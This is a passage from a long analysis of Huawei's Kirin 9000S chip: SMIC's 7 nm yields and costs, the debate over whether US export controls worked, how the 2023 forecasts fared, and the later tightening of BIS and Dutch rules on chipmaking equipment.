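TSMC's 7 nm process in volume production is a better comparison. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported that the process had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. That would give a yield of about 91 percent on a die the size of the Kirin 9000S. TSMC reached this level without EUV, so a 7 nm fab can get good yields with multipatterning. But TSMC had moved directly from a 10 nm process that used over 95 percent of the same tools, and its American suppliers were free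 to help.

The leak that Patel mentioned is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Twice 0.09 is 0.18 defects per cm², which implies a yield of about 82 percent. The leaker may have been comparing SMIC with TSMC at an earlier stage, in which case the yield could be much lower. The model only counts dies ruined by random defects. Huawei would also have rejected some that worked too slowly, and could have saved others by switching off a faulty part.

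### What a good die costs

A foundry spends about the same on a wafer however many of its dies work, so the cost per working die rises as yield falls. CSIS assumed 550 Kirin dies per wafer, which is reasonable because a 300 mm wafer has the area of about 640 such dies, including their protective edges, and some of that area is lost at the round rim and to the saw cuts between dies. CSIS also assumed a price of $10,000 per wafer, comparable to what Apple had paid TSMC for 7 nm.

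The table applies these assumptions to several yields. The last column adds 45 percent, the midpoint of the price premium range that the *Financial Times* reported.

| Yield | Defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer | Each, at $10,000 a wafer | Each, at $14,500 a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% (TSMC's defect density) | 0.09 | 500 | $20 | $29 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 275 | $36 | $53 |
| one third | 1.03 | 183 | $55 | $79 |
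| 30% | 1.13 | 165 | $61 | $88 |

These figures leave out packaging, testing and HiSilicon's design work. They are also what Huawei would pay. SMIC's own costs could be lower, because the $10,000 was TSMC's price and included a healthy profit, or higher, because SMIC was running a smaller line with less experience and had stockpiled parts to keep it going.

The *Financial Times* report, as relayed by Asia Times, does not specify whether the premium applies to each wafer or to each working chip. The last column assumes it applies to each wafer, so Huawei pays the higher price and also bears the loss from bad dies. If SMIC instead charged for each working chip, the price would already cover the bad dies. Huawei would then pay about $29 per chip, 45 percent more than the $20 at TSMC's yield, and SMIC would absorb any further loss.

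All of these prices are manageable for an expensive phone. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo research company cited by CSIS, estimated in 2022 that Apple paid TSMC $46 for a 5 nm processor and $110 for its 4 nm successor. The cheapest and most expensive cases in the table differ by $68, or 7 percent of the Mate 60 Pro's price of about $960. On a $200 phone, $68 would be a third of the price, so poor yields matter much more for Huawei's cheaper models.

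### From wafers to phones

As a deliberate upper limit, CSIS calculated that SMIC's planned 7 nm fab capacity of 35,000 wafers a month would supply 231 million phones a year if every die worked. The number falls to about 116 million at a 50 percent yield, 77 million at one third and 69 million at 30 percent.

SMIC's capacity was far below that in 2023. An industry source told CSIS that SN1 and SN2 together could process 35,000 FinFET wafers a month and that roughly a third of these were for 7 nm chips. That is about 11,700 wafers a month, enough for 39 million phone chips a year at a 50 percent yield, 26 million at 33 percent or 23 million at 30 percent. CSIS's sources expected the two fabs to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, but SMIC also had to serve its 14 nm customers.

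Early in 2023, Huawei told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. After the Mate 60 Pro's launch, CSIS reported that projected sales for 2023 had been revised to about 40 million, half of them phones with the new chip. Analysts with contacts in Huawei's supply chain reported expected sales of 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with SMIC processors. To make 60 million processors in a year, SMIC would have needed about 18,000 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield, or 30,000 at 30 percent. At either yield, it would have had to expand its 7 nm line quickly.

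Huawei has since announced that it shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, which allows a rough check. It gave the total at a briefing on 13 October 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The total may include products other than phones. 凤凰网's *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the same briefing, uses a term for consumer devices in general, though the product lines it names, from the premium Mate to the budget Enjoy, are best known for phones. Some of the cheaper devices may also contain older Kirin chips that did not need a 7 nm process.

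The forecasts were almost certainly too high. If they had been right, Huawei would have sold close to 80 million phones with the new processors by the end of 2024. That would leave little more than 20 million devices for the next 21 months, or around 12 million a year. Yet Huawei was China's largest phone seller in the second quarter of 2026, with 22.6 percent of the market and shipments up 19.4 percent on the year, according to IDC figures in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The comeback much more likely started slowly and sped up later. The total can't show whether too few chips or too few buyers held it back.

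On average, Huawei shipped about 32 million Kirin devices a year. If all had used dies like the Kirin 9000S, SMIC would have needed about 9,700 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield and 16,200 at 30 percent. The 7 nm line that CSIS's source described could have met the first figure without expanding. The second would have required some expansion, but much less than SMIC was planning. The shipments therefore rule out a token production run, but SMIC could have supported them even if many of its dies were defective.

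Later processors probably used more wafers per phone. According to a Wccftech report on a teardown, the die of the Kirin 9020, also made on N+2, is 15 percent larger than that of its predecessor, the Kirin 9010. If the Kirin 9000S die were enlarged by the same proportion, about 480 would fit on a wafer, and with 0.65 defects per cm² the yield would fall from 50 to 45 percent. Each wafer would then produce about 22 percent fewer good chips. SMIC could have offset this by reducing defects, and probably did to some extent as it gained experience.

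### SMIC's accounts

In May 2024, two analysts saw signs in SMIC's accounts that it was losing a lot of money on Huawei's chips. Light Reading's *Huawei's 5G phones and the cost to China's biggest chipmaker* (2024) reports that SMIC's first-quarter sales rose 20 percent from a year earlier, to about $1.75 billion, while its cost of sales rose 31 percent. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, fell from about 21 percent to less than 14. Richard Windsor of Radio Free Mobile attributed part of the weakness to a growing share of multipatterned chips, and Earl Lum of EJL Wireless Research saw a possible "yield hit". SMIC mostly blamed depreciation of newly installed equipment.

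Windsor's explanation was at least possible. Seven points of margin on $1.75 billion is about $120 million. If SMIC processed 35,000 wafers for Huawei that quarter, as CSIS's capacity estimate would suggest, it would have had to earn $3,500 less on each wafer than at its usual margin. At a price of $10,000 per wafer, SMIC would have lost about $1,400 on each. But SMIC's explanation also fits, since a fab's depreciation begins before its new machines are fully used.

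The theory also depends on how Huawei pays. A foundry that sells whole wafers gets the same revenue whether 30 or 90 percent of the dies work, and the customer bears the loss. Poor yield would lower SMIC's margin only if SMIC charged by the working chip or compensated Huawei with a discount or free wafers.

Growing phone shipments did not cut further into SMIC's profits, though Light Reading had suggested they might if the analysts were right. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at $4.456 billion, up 22 percent. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) reports revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a gross margin of 29.9 percent, up from 25.3 percent in the previous quarter and 22.0 percent a year earlier. SMIC expected the margin to fall to between 26 and 28 percent in the fourth quarter, still about twice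 the level that had worried Windsor and Lum.

Most of the improvement probably has little to do with 7 nm. SMIC attributed the improvement to fuller fabs and a change in its product mix. It was using 97.3 percent of its capacity, and depreciation and amortisation made up about 42 percent of its cost of sales, so each additional wafer spread large fixed costs over more output. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, pointed to AI-related demand for power chips, speciality memory and controllers. These are mostly made on older nodes.

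A loss on the 7 nm line could easily go unnoticed in results of this size. SMIC sold the equivalent of about 3 million 200 mm wafers in the quarter. By area, 35,000 wafers for Huawei would be less than 3 percent of that, though at $10,000 each they would bring in 11 percent of revenue. If SMIC lost $100 million on them, its overall margin would be about three points lower, but the other fabs would still earn it a comfortable profit. The rising margin therefore shows that Huawei's phones did not drag down the whole company, but SMIC could still be making the chips at a loss.

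Outside investors in SMIC's subsidiaries may bear part of any such loss. About a third of SMIC's profit in the quarter, $223 million of $651 million, belonged to these investors, so the partly owned subsidiaries evidently made money as a group. CSIS mentions Chinese government investors in connection with SN1, the 14 nm fab, but SMIC's consolidated results do not show how much any one plant earned.

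SMIC's revenue from phone chips is more informative. It made up 14.3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which 凤凰网 calculates as about $440 million, about 10 percent less than a year earlier. This includes every phone chip SMIC makes, at any node. At a 50 percent yield and $10,000 per wafer, Huawei's average of 32 million chips a year would bring SMIC about $290 million a quarter, which is within that total. At a 30 percent yield and $14,500 per wafer, it would bring in about $700 million, far more than SMIC earned from all phone chips.

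This test is rough because it applies a three-year average to one quarter, and because SMIC may have counted some Kirin chips under computers and tablets or in another category. But it suggests that the lowest yield and the highest wafer price are unlikely to have lasted together. Probably either SMIC wasted less silicon than the *Financial Times*'s experts thought, or Huawei paid less per wafer than the reported premium implies.

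### Who can pay for the waste

At the average of 32 million chips a year, the extra cost is large but manageable. Compared with a $20 die at TSMC's yield and price, a 50 percent yield adds about $0.5 billion a year, and a 30 percent yield with the reported premium adds about $2.2 billion.

CSIS suggested that Huawei's phone business might need large subsidies if yields stayed low. It calculated that buying SMIC's entire 7 nm output would cost $4.2 billion a year at the planned capacity of 35,000 wafers a month. At the capacity SMIC was giving to 7 nm in 2023, the cost would have been $1.4 billion. The Chinese government could cover either sum, but these calculations are not evidence that anyone paid it. In September 2023 Reuters reported that China was preparing a new $40 billion chip fund, and the government increased its tax deduction for chip companies' research to 120 percent of what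 they spend. Such support lowers the cost of building and improving a fab, so SMIC could benefit even without subsidies for phones.

Huawei could also pay for the waste itself. Xinhua reported that the company spent $17.9 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, even the $2.2 billion case would be about 6 percent of a year's research and development spending. Huawei also had more to lose than the profit on each phone, because without SMIC it would have had no 5G processor.

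Huawei can pass part of the cost on to buyers, as long as they will pay a premium price for a phone with a slower and less efficient processor. Many in China have done so, out of patriotism or because they like the rest of the phone. Official policy may have helped. CSIS reports that the Chinese government told its employees and those of state-owned companies not to use Apple phones, and CSIS expected nationalist pressure to buy Huawei phones instead. This protected market lets Huawei keep its prices up without an explicit subsidy, but it would not help Huawei sell the same phones abroad.

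Money cannot solve the capacity shortage as easily. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 fifteen AI chip companies were competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm-class production. Phone processors need the same lines. At Huawei's average volume, a 30 percent yield requires about 6,500 more wafers a month than a 50 percent yield. A subsidy can pay for those wafers, but SMIC can free them for other customers only by reducing defects.

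## What the chip was said to prove

Within weeks of the teardown, some people were citing the Kirin 9000S as proof that the US controls had failed, and others as proof that they were working. Still others thought that Washington had the right aim but had acted late and left gaps, or that it had made things worse by giving Huawei and SMIC a common cause. Hardly anyone disputed TechInsights' findings, but people disagreed about what the controls should have achieved by 2023 and what SMIC would have been making without them.

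### "The export controls are failing"

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) made the most forceful case against the controls in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published on 12 September. They argued that BIS had set out to limit China's ability to make the most advanced chips, yet SMIC had just made its best chip so far, could still import nearly all the machines it wanted and faced no obvious barrier to expansion.

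To show how good SMIC's process was, Patel and colleagues compared the Kirin 9000S with a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung made on a process it calls 4 nm. Both chips contain the same small processor core, which the British company Arm designs and licenses. Any difference in the cores' speed or power consumption should therefore have come mainly from the manufacturing, and there was almost none. The comparison makes SMIC's process look somewhat better than it was, because they attributed part of the result to problems with Samsung's process. Reviewers had found the Kirin less efficient than a 7 nm chip from TSMC. Patel and colleagues had also heard that SMIC had only about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which would mean that some 86 percent of the dies worked, far more than the half that CSIS's sources reported.

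Patel and colleagues forecast that if the rules stayed as they were, SMIC could easily reach 30,000 7 nm wafers a month, and within two years Chinese companies would have large numbers of AI processors as good as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. They expected Huawei to have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026. They estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is only about 30 percent of the cost of processing such a wafer, so the whole wafer would cost a little under 20 percent more, before counting the extra dies lost to defects.

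Anger in Congress was mostly about enforcement. Republican members wrote to the head of BIS on 14 September that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by the agency's inability to write and enforce its rules (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They thought the chip suggested a violation. CSIS agreed, but its reason had little to do with the fab rule. The foreign direct product rule, as BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020, restricts foundries from making chips for Huawei with American equipment, even if the foundry is also in China and bought the equipment years earlier. SMIC could therefore have bought every machine legally and still have broken American law by selling Huawei the chip. Because that sale took place inside China, BIS could not stop it at a border and could only punish it afterwards.

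The phone is a poor test of the October 2022 rule, because SMIC had the machines and was already making simpler 7 nm chips when BIS wrote it. Patel and colleagues thought that controls could work but that BIS had done too little. They wrote that the US and its allies could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks" by restricting immersion scanners and their servicing, light-sensitive resist, masks and a long list of other equipment. The phone supports their view better than the broader claim that sanctions had failed, because it showed what SMIC could do with machines that were still on sale.

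### "Years behind"

Gina Raimondo, whose department wrote the rules, was less confident at first than she was later. On 19 September 2023 she told a House committee that the phone's launch during her visit had "upset" her. She said the only good news, if there was any, was that the government had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", as Toh reported in *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*. She also asked for more money, enforcement agents and technical experts for BIS, as the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives shows. In October she told lawmakers that the chip showed a need for "different tools", according to a news story in SemiWiki's *Raimondo says Huawei chip shows need for ‘different tools’*.

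By April 2024 Raimondo was citing the chip as evidence that the controls were working. In CBS News' *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production* (2024), a *60 Minutes* interview, she said it was "years behind what we have in the United States". The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, asked whether "we" meant Taiwan, and Raimondo conceded the point. Bloomberg Law's *Raimondo Says Huawei’s Chip Breakthrough Is Years Behind US Tech* (2024) reported her claim but also noted that 7 nm was generations ahead of where the US had hoped to stop China.

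The chip was years behind, but SMIC had also been behind before the controls. In 2019 it was selling 14 nm chips while TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips, a lead of two generations counting 10 nm. In September 2023 SMIC was making 7 nm chips while Apple was launching a phone with a 3 nm chip from TSMC, again a lead of two generations counting 5 nm. The controls may have kept SMIC from closing the gap, but the gap's existence is not evidence that they did.

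Raimondo's remark about scale is harder to judge because she gave no number. The Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’* (2023) took her to mean a scale that would let China keep up with the United States. Huawei's later shipments are consistent with her remark if it is read that way, but they contradict the hope that SMIC could make only token quantities.

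Hudson Institute's *The Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working* bases its case on cost instead. It argues that without EUV, SMIC could make 7 nm chips only expensively and with poor yields, so Beijing had to support them with subsidies and by keeping officials away from iPhones. That in turn would encourage Apple to move production and jobs out of China. Its main financial evidence is that SMIC's operating profit fell about 85 percent in the second quarter of 2023. But that figure covers the whole company, during a slump in the chip market and before the phone went on sale. The essay also attributes TSMC's good 7 nm yields to EUV, but TSMC had reached them with DUV.

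Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch made the same case more carefully in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. They expected 7 nm production on DUV machines to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term, and thought Huawei might be able to put the chip in only a small fraction of its phones. They also said the lack of EUV would put a "hard stop" on anything smaller than 7 nm.

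Some defenders of the controls also pointed to China's behaviour. Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, a post on an economics blog, notes that shortly before a G20 summit China had suggested trading action on climate change for an end to the controls. China would hardly have done so if the controls were helping its chip industry. Defense One's *Size isn’t everything* (2023) similarly takes Beijing's constant complaints as a sign that the controls hurt. They probably did, but a government can reasonably object to a measure that does it great harm now even if it expects to come out stronger in ten years.

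### A sound aim, late and with gaps

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of the phone, supported the aim of the controls but said plainly that SMIC's best technology had advanced when Washington meant to set it back. He mainly blamed the timing, since SMIC had bought most of what it needed before October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls only in 2023. He also thought the end-use rule was not working as intended.

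Allen was struck by how surprised Washington seemed. Chinese executives had commented publicly in July 2023 on reports that Huawei would return to 5G with a 7 nm chip from SMIC. On 6 September, Jake Sullivan was still waiting for more information about the chip. The trade press was calmer. In *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, van Gerven thought the chip should surprise nobody, since China had only recently lost access to the equipment.

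This account fits the purchase records and production dates better than the others. Its weakness is that a supporter of controls can blame almost any Chinese advance on another gap in them. Allen at least described the drastic steps needed to close the gaps. He thought even a complete ban on American sales to SMIC might not shut its two advanced Shanghai fabs. The only clear path he saw to shutting them was for the US, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales to all of China, especially of raw materials, together and without warning.

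Restrictions that broad would also hit companies selling equipment and materials for ordinary chips. Three weeks before the October rule, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American firms and might do little to slow Chinese ones. There is some later evidence of lost sales. Seth's *US firms pay price* reports a 2026 US-China Business Council survey in which nearly half of 175 respondents were affected by US export controls and sanctions. About 61 percent of those, or roughly 50 companies, were losing sales to Chinese competitors. The council represents businesses that want to trade with China, and its survey was not limited to chipmaking.

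### A common cause and a captive market

Chinese state media at first presented the phone as a defeat for Washington. Editorials quoted by CSIS called the sanctions ineffective and said "extreme suppression" had failed. Fake advertisements in China showed Raimondo promoting the phone. A more measured editorial, quoted by Defense One, accepted that the controls might cause China trouble in the short term but predicted that they would not favour the United States in the long run. The state-run Global Times still carried a similar view in November 2026. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts expect tighter controls to restrict access to computing power and speed up the move to Chinese chips.

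Outside China, *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, made much the same argument, that the sanctions had "fuelled innovation". Before 2020 Huawei had TSMC and little reason to use a weaker foundry. Once it lost TSMC, it needed SMIC, which gained a large customer willing to buy difficult, expensive wafers while SMIC learned to make them. Patel and colleagues compared this with the way Apple's orders help TSMC introduce each new process. In March 2023, CSIS notes, the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, with Huawei effectively in charge. The pressure on officials to give up iPhones then helped Huawei's phones find buyers.

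The memory maker YMTC is perhaps the best example of controls changing a company's behaviour. Nikkei Asia reported in May 2021 that YMTC had kept more than 800 people working full time for two years to remove American suppliers. BIS did not put YMTC on the Entity List until December 2022, so the company was reacting to what had happened to other companies. Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, though mostly in equipment for older nodes. Nearly all of that rise came before the October rule, so if controls caused it, it was the earlier controls on Huawei, SMIC and other companies that did.

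The usual reply is that China wanted self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015, which aimed to basically replace imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025. The roadmap came two and a half years before the US began the present era of controls by restricting chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) likewise calls self-reliance longstanding Communist Party doctrine.

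The reply answers the idea that Washington gave Beijing its goal, but it is weaker on the companies, which had kept buying abroad despite the government's plans. As late as September 2020, SMIC regarded an American toolmaker as its most important partner. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues, in a version of the point that the reply does not refute, that the controls helped convince Chinese firms, as well as policymakers, that self-sufficiency was no longer optional.

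Even so, that doesn't mean the US should lift the controls, which could strengthen China's determination and still leave it with worse machines. The Strategist concluded that Washington should tighten the controls, because Chinese companies would not go back to American suppliers and relaxing the rules would only help them catch up. Noahpinion reached the same conclusion.

Later evidence for the backfire argument is often weaker than its headlines. TechRadar's September 2026 article *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relies on a Morgan Stanley analysis, reported by the South China Morning Post, of 229 companies listing on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings addressed an area where China depends on foreign technology, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. These figures show which companies are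 raising money on one stock exchange, but not whether their products work or what the companies would have done without the controls.

The evidence of a change in demand is better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of older chips were turning to domestic suppliers partly to hedge against new controls, but also because of government pressure and improved products. It cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese companies would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

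### Freeze or delay

Much of the disagreement arose because each side judged the controls by a different standard. The chip shows that the controls did not hold SMIC at 14 nm, but it is consistent with their having made SMIC's progress slower and more expensive.

Noahpinion argued that the controls should be judged by whether they delay China, using a Cold War comparison from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*. The Soviet Union copied all of America's most advanced chips but could not make them reliably in large batches, so its military had fewer of them for precision weapons. By that standard, a working sample proves little unless SMIC can produce the chip in volume. However, China has far more engineers than the Soviet Union had, and SMIC, unlike the Soviet factories, had bought much of the same equipment as its competitors. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*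 (Wessner, 2026) similarly argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

Judging whether the controls delayed SMIC requires an estimate of what it would have made without them, because almost any chip it could have produced in 2023 would be consistent with delay.

### SMIC without the controls

The answer depends on which controls one removes. Suppose first that BIS had never issued the October 2022 rule but everything else had stayed the same. SMIC would probably have made much the same chip at much the same time. According to CSIS, it had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so about three quarters of the time between then and the phone's launch had passed before the rule existed. The first wafers for the phone must have entered the fab by late spring 2023, which leaves perhaps eight months of development under the rule. Without the rule,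 SMIC might have had better yields, because it would not have lost its American service engineers just as it was preparing a difficult product for volume production.

Removing the EUV ban as well makes a bigger difference, because ASML had been ready to deliver. TSMC took a little over two years to go from volume production at 7 nm, in April 2018, to the 5 nm chip in Huawei's 2020 phones. If SMIC had matched that pace from its first 7 nm chips in July 2021, it could have had a 5 nm phone chip in late 2023. That is close to a best case, because TSMC had more experience and had already tried EUV on a version of its 7 nm process. A more cautious guess is that by 2023 SMIC would have had a 7 nm process with fewer masks and better yields, and a 5 nm process still in development. On either guess, most of the delay the controls caused at the leading edge came from the Dutch refusal, years before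 the October rule, to license EUV machines.

If the US had also left Huawei alone, Huawei would almost certainly have stayed with TSMC, and its 2023 phone would have had a better chip from Taiwan. SMIC could have bought better machines but would have lacked its most important 7 nm customer. This is the best support for the argument that the controls backfired, but SMIC was already developing N+2 before May 2020, when BIS began to cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it was heading for 7 nm with or without Huawei. The controls on Huawei probably affected how many 7 nm wafers SMIC sold and how quickly it learned from making them.

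### How the forecasts fared

Several of the people arguing in 2023 made predictions, and by late 2026 some of those could be checked.

| Forecast or claim in 2023 | Source | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A "true 5nm" Huawei chip in 2025 or 2026 | Patel and colleagues | SMIC's N+3 process, often called 5 nm, was in production by early 2026 |
| The controls do not limit SMIC's capacity | Patel and colleagues | In July 2026 fifteen AI chip companies were competing for its 7 nm-class wafers |
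| The 7 nm chip may reach only a small fraction of Huawei's phones | Schleich and Reinsch | By October 2026 Huawei had shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips |
| A "hard stop" below 7 nm without EUV | Schleich and Reinsch | SMIC went on to N+3 without EUV |

Patel and colleagues were most accurate about technology. They assumed that governments would leave the rules alone, and SMIC produced N+3 even though governments tightened them. Whether N+3 is a "true" 5 nm process depends on its dimensions, not on what people call it. Patel and colleagues were less accurate about capacity. They were confident that SMIC could expand almost at will, which is hard to reconcile with the shortage of 2026, although the later controls and the demand for AI chips may both have contributed to it.

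Those who thought the controls were working underestimated how many phones Huawei would ship and how advanced a chip DUV lithography could make. Noahpinion also expected Chinese companies to lose market share over time because their chips would be expensive and slightly inferior. Huawei was the largest phone seller in China in the second quarter of 2026, but the post had allowed for a boost from official bans on iPhones, and its prediction also covered competition abroad. The defenders of the controls may still be right about cost, since SMIC has never published what its 7 nm line earns or loses.

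Supporters of the backfire argument correctly predicted that Chinese companies would keep replacing foreign suppliers, but they can't easily claim the equipment industry as a success yet. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose more than 53 percent in early 2025, but that Chinese firms still could not build the most precise machines needed for the most advanced nodes.

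## How governments tightened the fab controls, September 2023 to January 2025

Most of the tightening that followed the Mate 60 Pro grew out of earlier efforts. When the phone went on sale, Japan already required licences to export chipmaking machines, the Netherlands was about to, and the US government thought the Dutch rules left out too much. The phone's clearest effect was on a single SMIC plant, which BIS cut off from its remaining American suppliers a few months later. Over this period, BIS also came to rely less on sellers' judgement of which node a fab was running. It listed more machines by their technical properties and began telling sellers which fabs they could not supply.

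### The inquiry and the demands from Congress

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into the chip in September 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government still investigating alleged chip sanctions breach by SMIC*. A BIS spokesperson told Radio Free Asia (2023) that the agency wanted more information on the "purported 7nm chip", and that restrictions since 2019 had "knocked Huawei down". A Commerce spokesperson added that Huawei had reinvented itself at a substantial cost to the Chinese government, according to Business Standard's *US investigates made-in-China Huawei chip as alarm in Washington grows*.

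Ten House Republicans, including the chairs of four committees, called for much broader measures in a letter that the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent to BIS on 14 September. They demanded full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, which would freeze the companies' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. They also wanted BIS to revoke all existing licences for both companies, refuse new ones whatever the node, and apply a foreign direct product rule to them and all their subsidiaries. The letter also called for an import ban on SMIC chips that posed security risks and criminal charges against executives. These measures would have affected far more than 7 nm production, since most of SMIC's fabs make older chips for ordinary products.

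In a second letter, on 6 October, McCaul and Gallagher (2023) repeated the demand for blocking sanctions and urged BIS to update the October 2022 rule. They traced the problem to 2015, when BIS lifted controls on some chipmaking tools. BIS issued its update eleven days later, but the Biden administration never imposed the blocking sanctions.

The inquiry produced less. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised the "strongest action possible" (Xie, *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*, 2023). In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told Congress that SMIC had "potentially" broken the rules. He was referring to 7 nm chips made with American equipment that SMIC already had (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Whether making them broke the rules depends on the foreign direct product rule, and no new restriction on selling machines could settle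 that. Fourteen months after the inquiry opened, Michael McCaul was still asking BIS to inspect every SMIC plant (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, 2024). American officials can inspect plants in China only if the Chinese government agrees.

### More tools on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its revision of the fab rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) responds to 43 public comments on the 2022 version. The Mate 60 Pro may have led BIS to make some details stricter, but BIS was already working on the revision before the phone appeared.

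BIS moved most of the eleven deposition entries from the 2022 list into older categories of the Commerce Control List and added machines for etching, annealing, cleaning and lithography. It also added machines for epitaxy, which grows crystalline silicon on the wafer, and equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks. One entry covers etchers that cut straight down and have three features:

- a pulsed radio-frequency power source;
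- gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds;
- a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements.

A toolmaker can check such an entry against its own specifications without knowing anything about the buyer. This addressed one weakness of the end-use rule, which depended on what buyers told sellers. The listing also partly reversed BIS's 2015 decision to drop its controls on such etchers because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply them. BIS now argued that only Wassenaar members made machines as precise as those it was listing.

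It is hard to write a control-list entry that covers machines for 7 nm chips but not those for 65 nm. BIS narrowed its 2022 entry on tungsten deposition after a commenter pointed out that it described machines chipmakers had used at 90 nm and above for more than twenty years. It also dropped an entry on thin cobalt layers because it covered tools widely used at 65 nm. In several places BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed for", which exempts general-purpose machines but may let a fab adapt one to a process its maker did not intend.

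BIS concluded that, with limited exceptions, the added machines were used only for logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors. The list therefore covers the specialised minority of machines in a 7 nm fab. The large majority can also be used for older chips and stayed under the end-use rule. SMIC already had a working 7 nm line, so the new entries mostly affected its ability to expand that line and move to the next node.

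BIS also extended the licence requirement for listed machines, which had applied to exports to China and Macau, to all countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Belarus. It wanted a better view of where such equipment was going.

### Scanner thresholds and zero de minimis

Both the Dutch and the American rules use two numbers to define which DUV scanners are controlled. The first is resolution, which must be 45 nm or less when calculated by the Rayleigh formula with k₁ at its physical limit of 0.25. ASML's immersion scanners have a calculated resolution of about 36 nm. A dry scanner, which prints through air, cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so its resolution can be no better than about 48 nm. The threshold therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, but it doesn't distinguish between ASML's immersion models, because they all have the same numerical aperture.

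The Dutch and US controls both classify lithography machines by "dedicated chuck overlay", which means the overlay of a single machine. The Dutch set their threshold at 1.50 nm, which left out ASML's NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm. BIS used the same threshold but added a second band, from 1.50 to 2.4 nm, which includes the 1980Di.

| ASML scanner | Overlay on one machine | Dutch licence needed from | Covered by the US zero de minimis rule in November 2023 |
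|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 7 September 2024 | yes, if bound for advanced logic production |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | 1 September 2023 | no |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | 1 September 2023 | no |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1 September 2023 | no |

A scanner built in the Netherlands was normally exempt from American rules if controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of it, a share treated as too small to matter (de minimis). For scanners in the second band, BIS cut the allowance to zero, so any controlled American part brought a scanner under the rules. ASML's scanners contain American parts, including lasers that its subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego.

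The zero allowance applied only if the scanner was for developing or producing advanced logic chips and the exporting country had no export controls of its own on the machine. BIS noted that Japan had put immersion scanners on its control list in July 2023, which left ASML as the provision's target.

The United States wanted tighter controls before anyone took the Mate 60 Pro apart. When the Dutch export rules came out at the end of June 2023, Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with them.

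Whether the scanner restriction applied still depended on what a fab made. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, told analysts that the 1980 series was now "off limits for a handful of fabs" but that most Chinese customers would not need a licence (Bits&Chips, 2023). The South China Morning Post's *Updated US export controls could cover ASML's workhorse machine* describes the series as a mainstay of Chinese fabs at both advanced and older nodes. SMIC could therefore keep ordering the scanner for a 28 nm fab. If that fab shared work with an advanced one next door, as SemiAnalysis later suspected, the restriction would be much less effective.

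### What BIS still left to sellers

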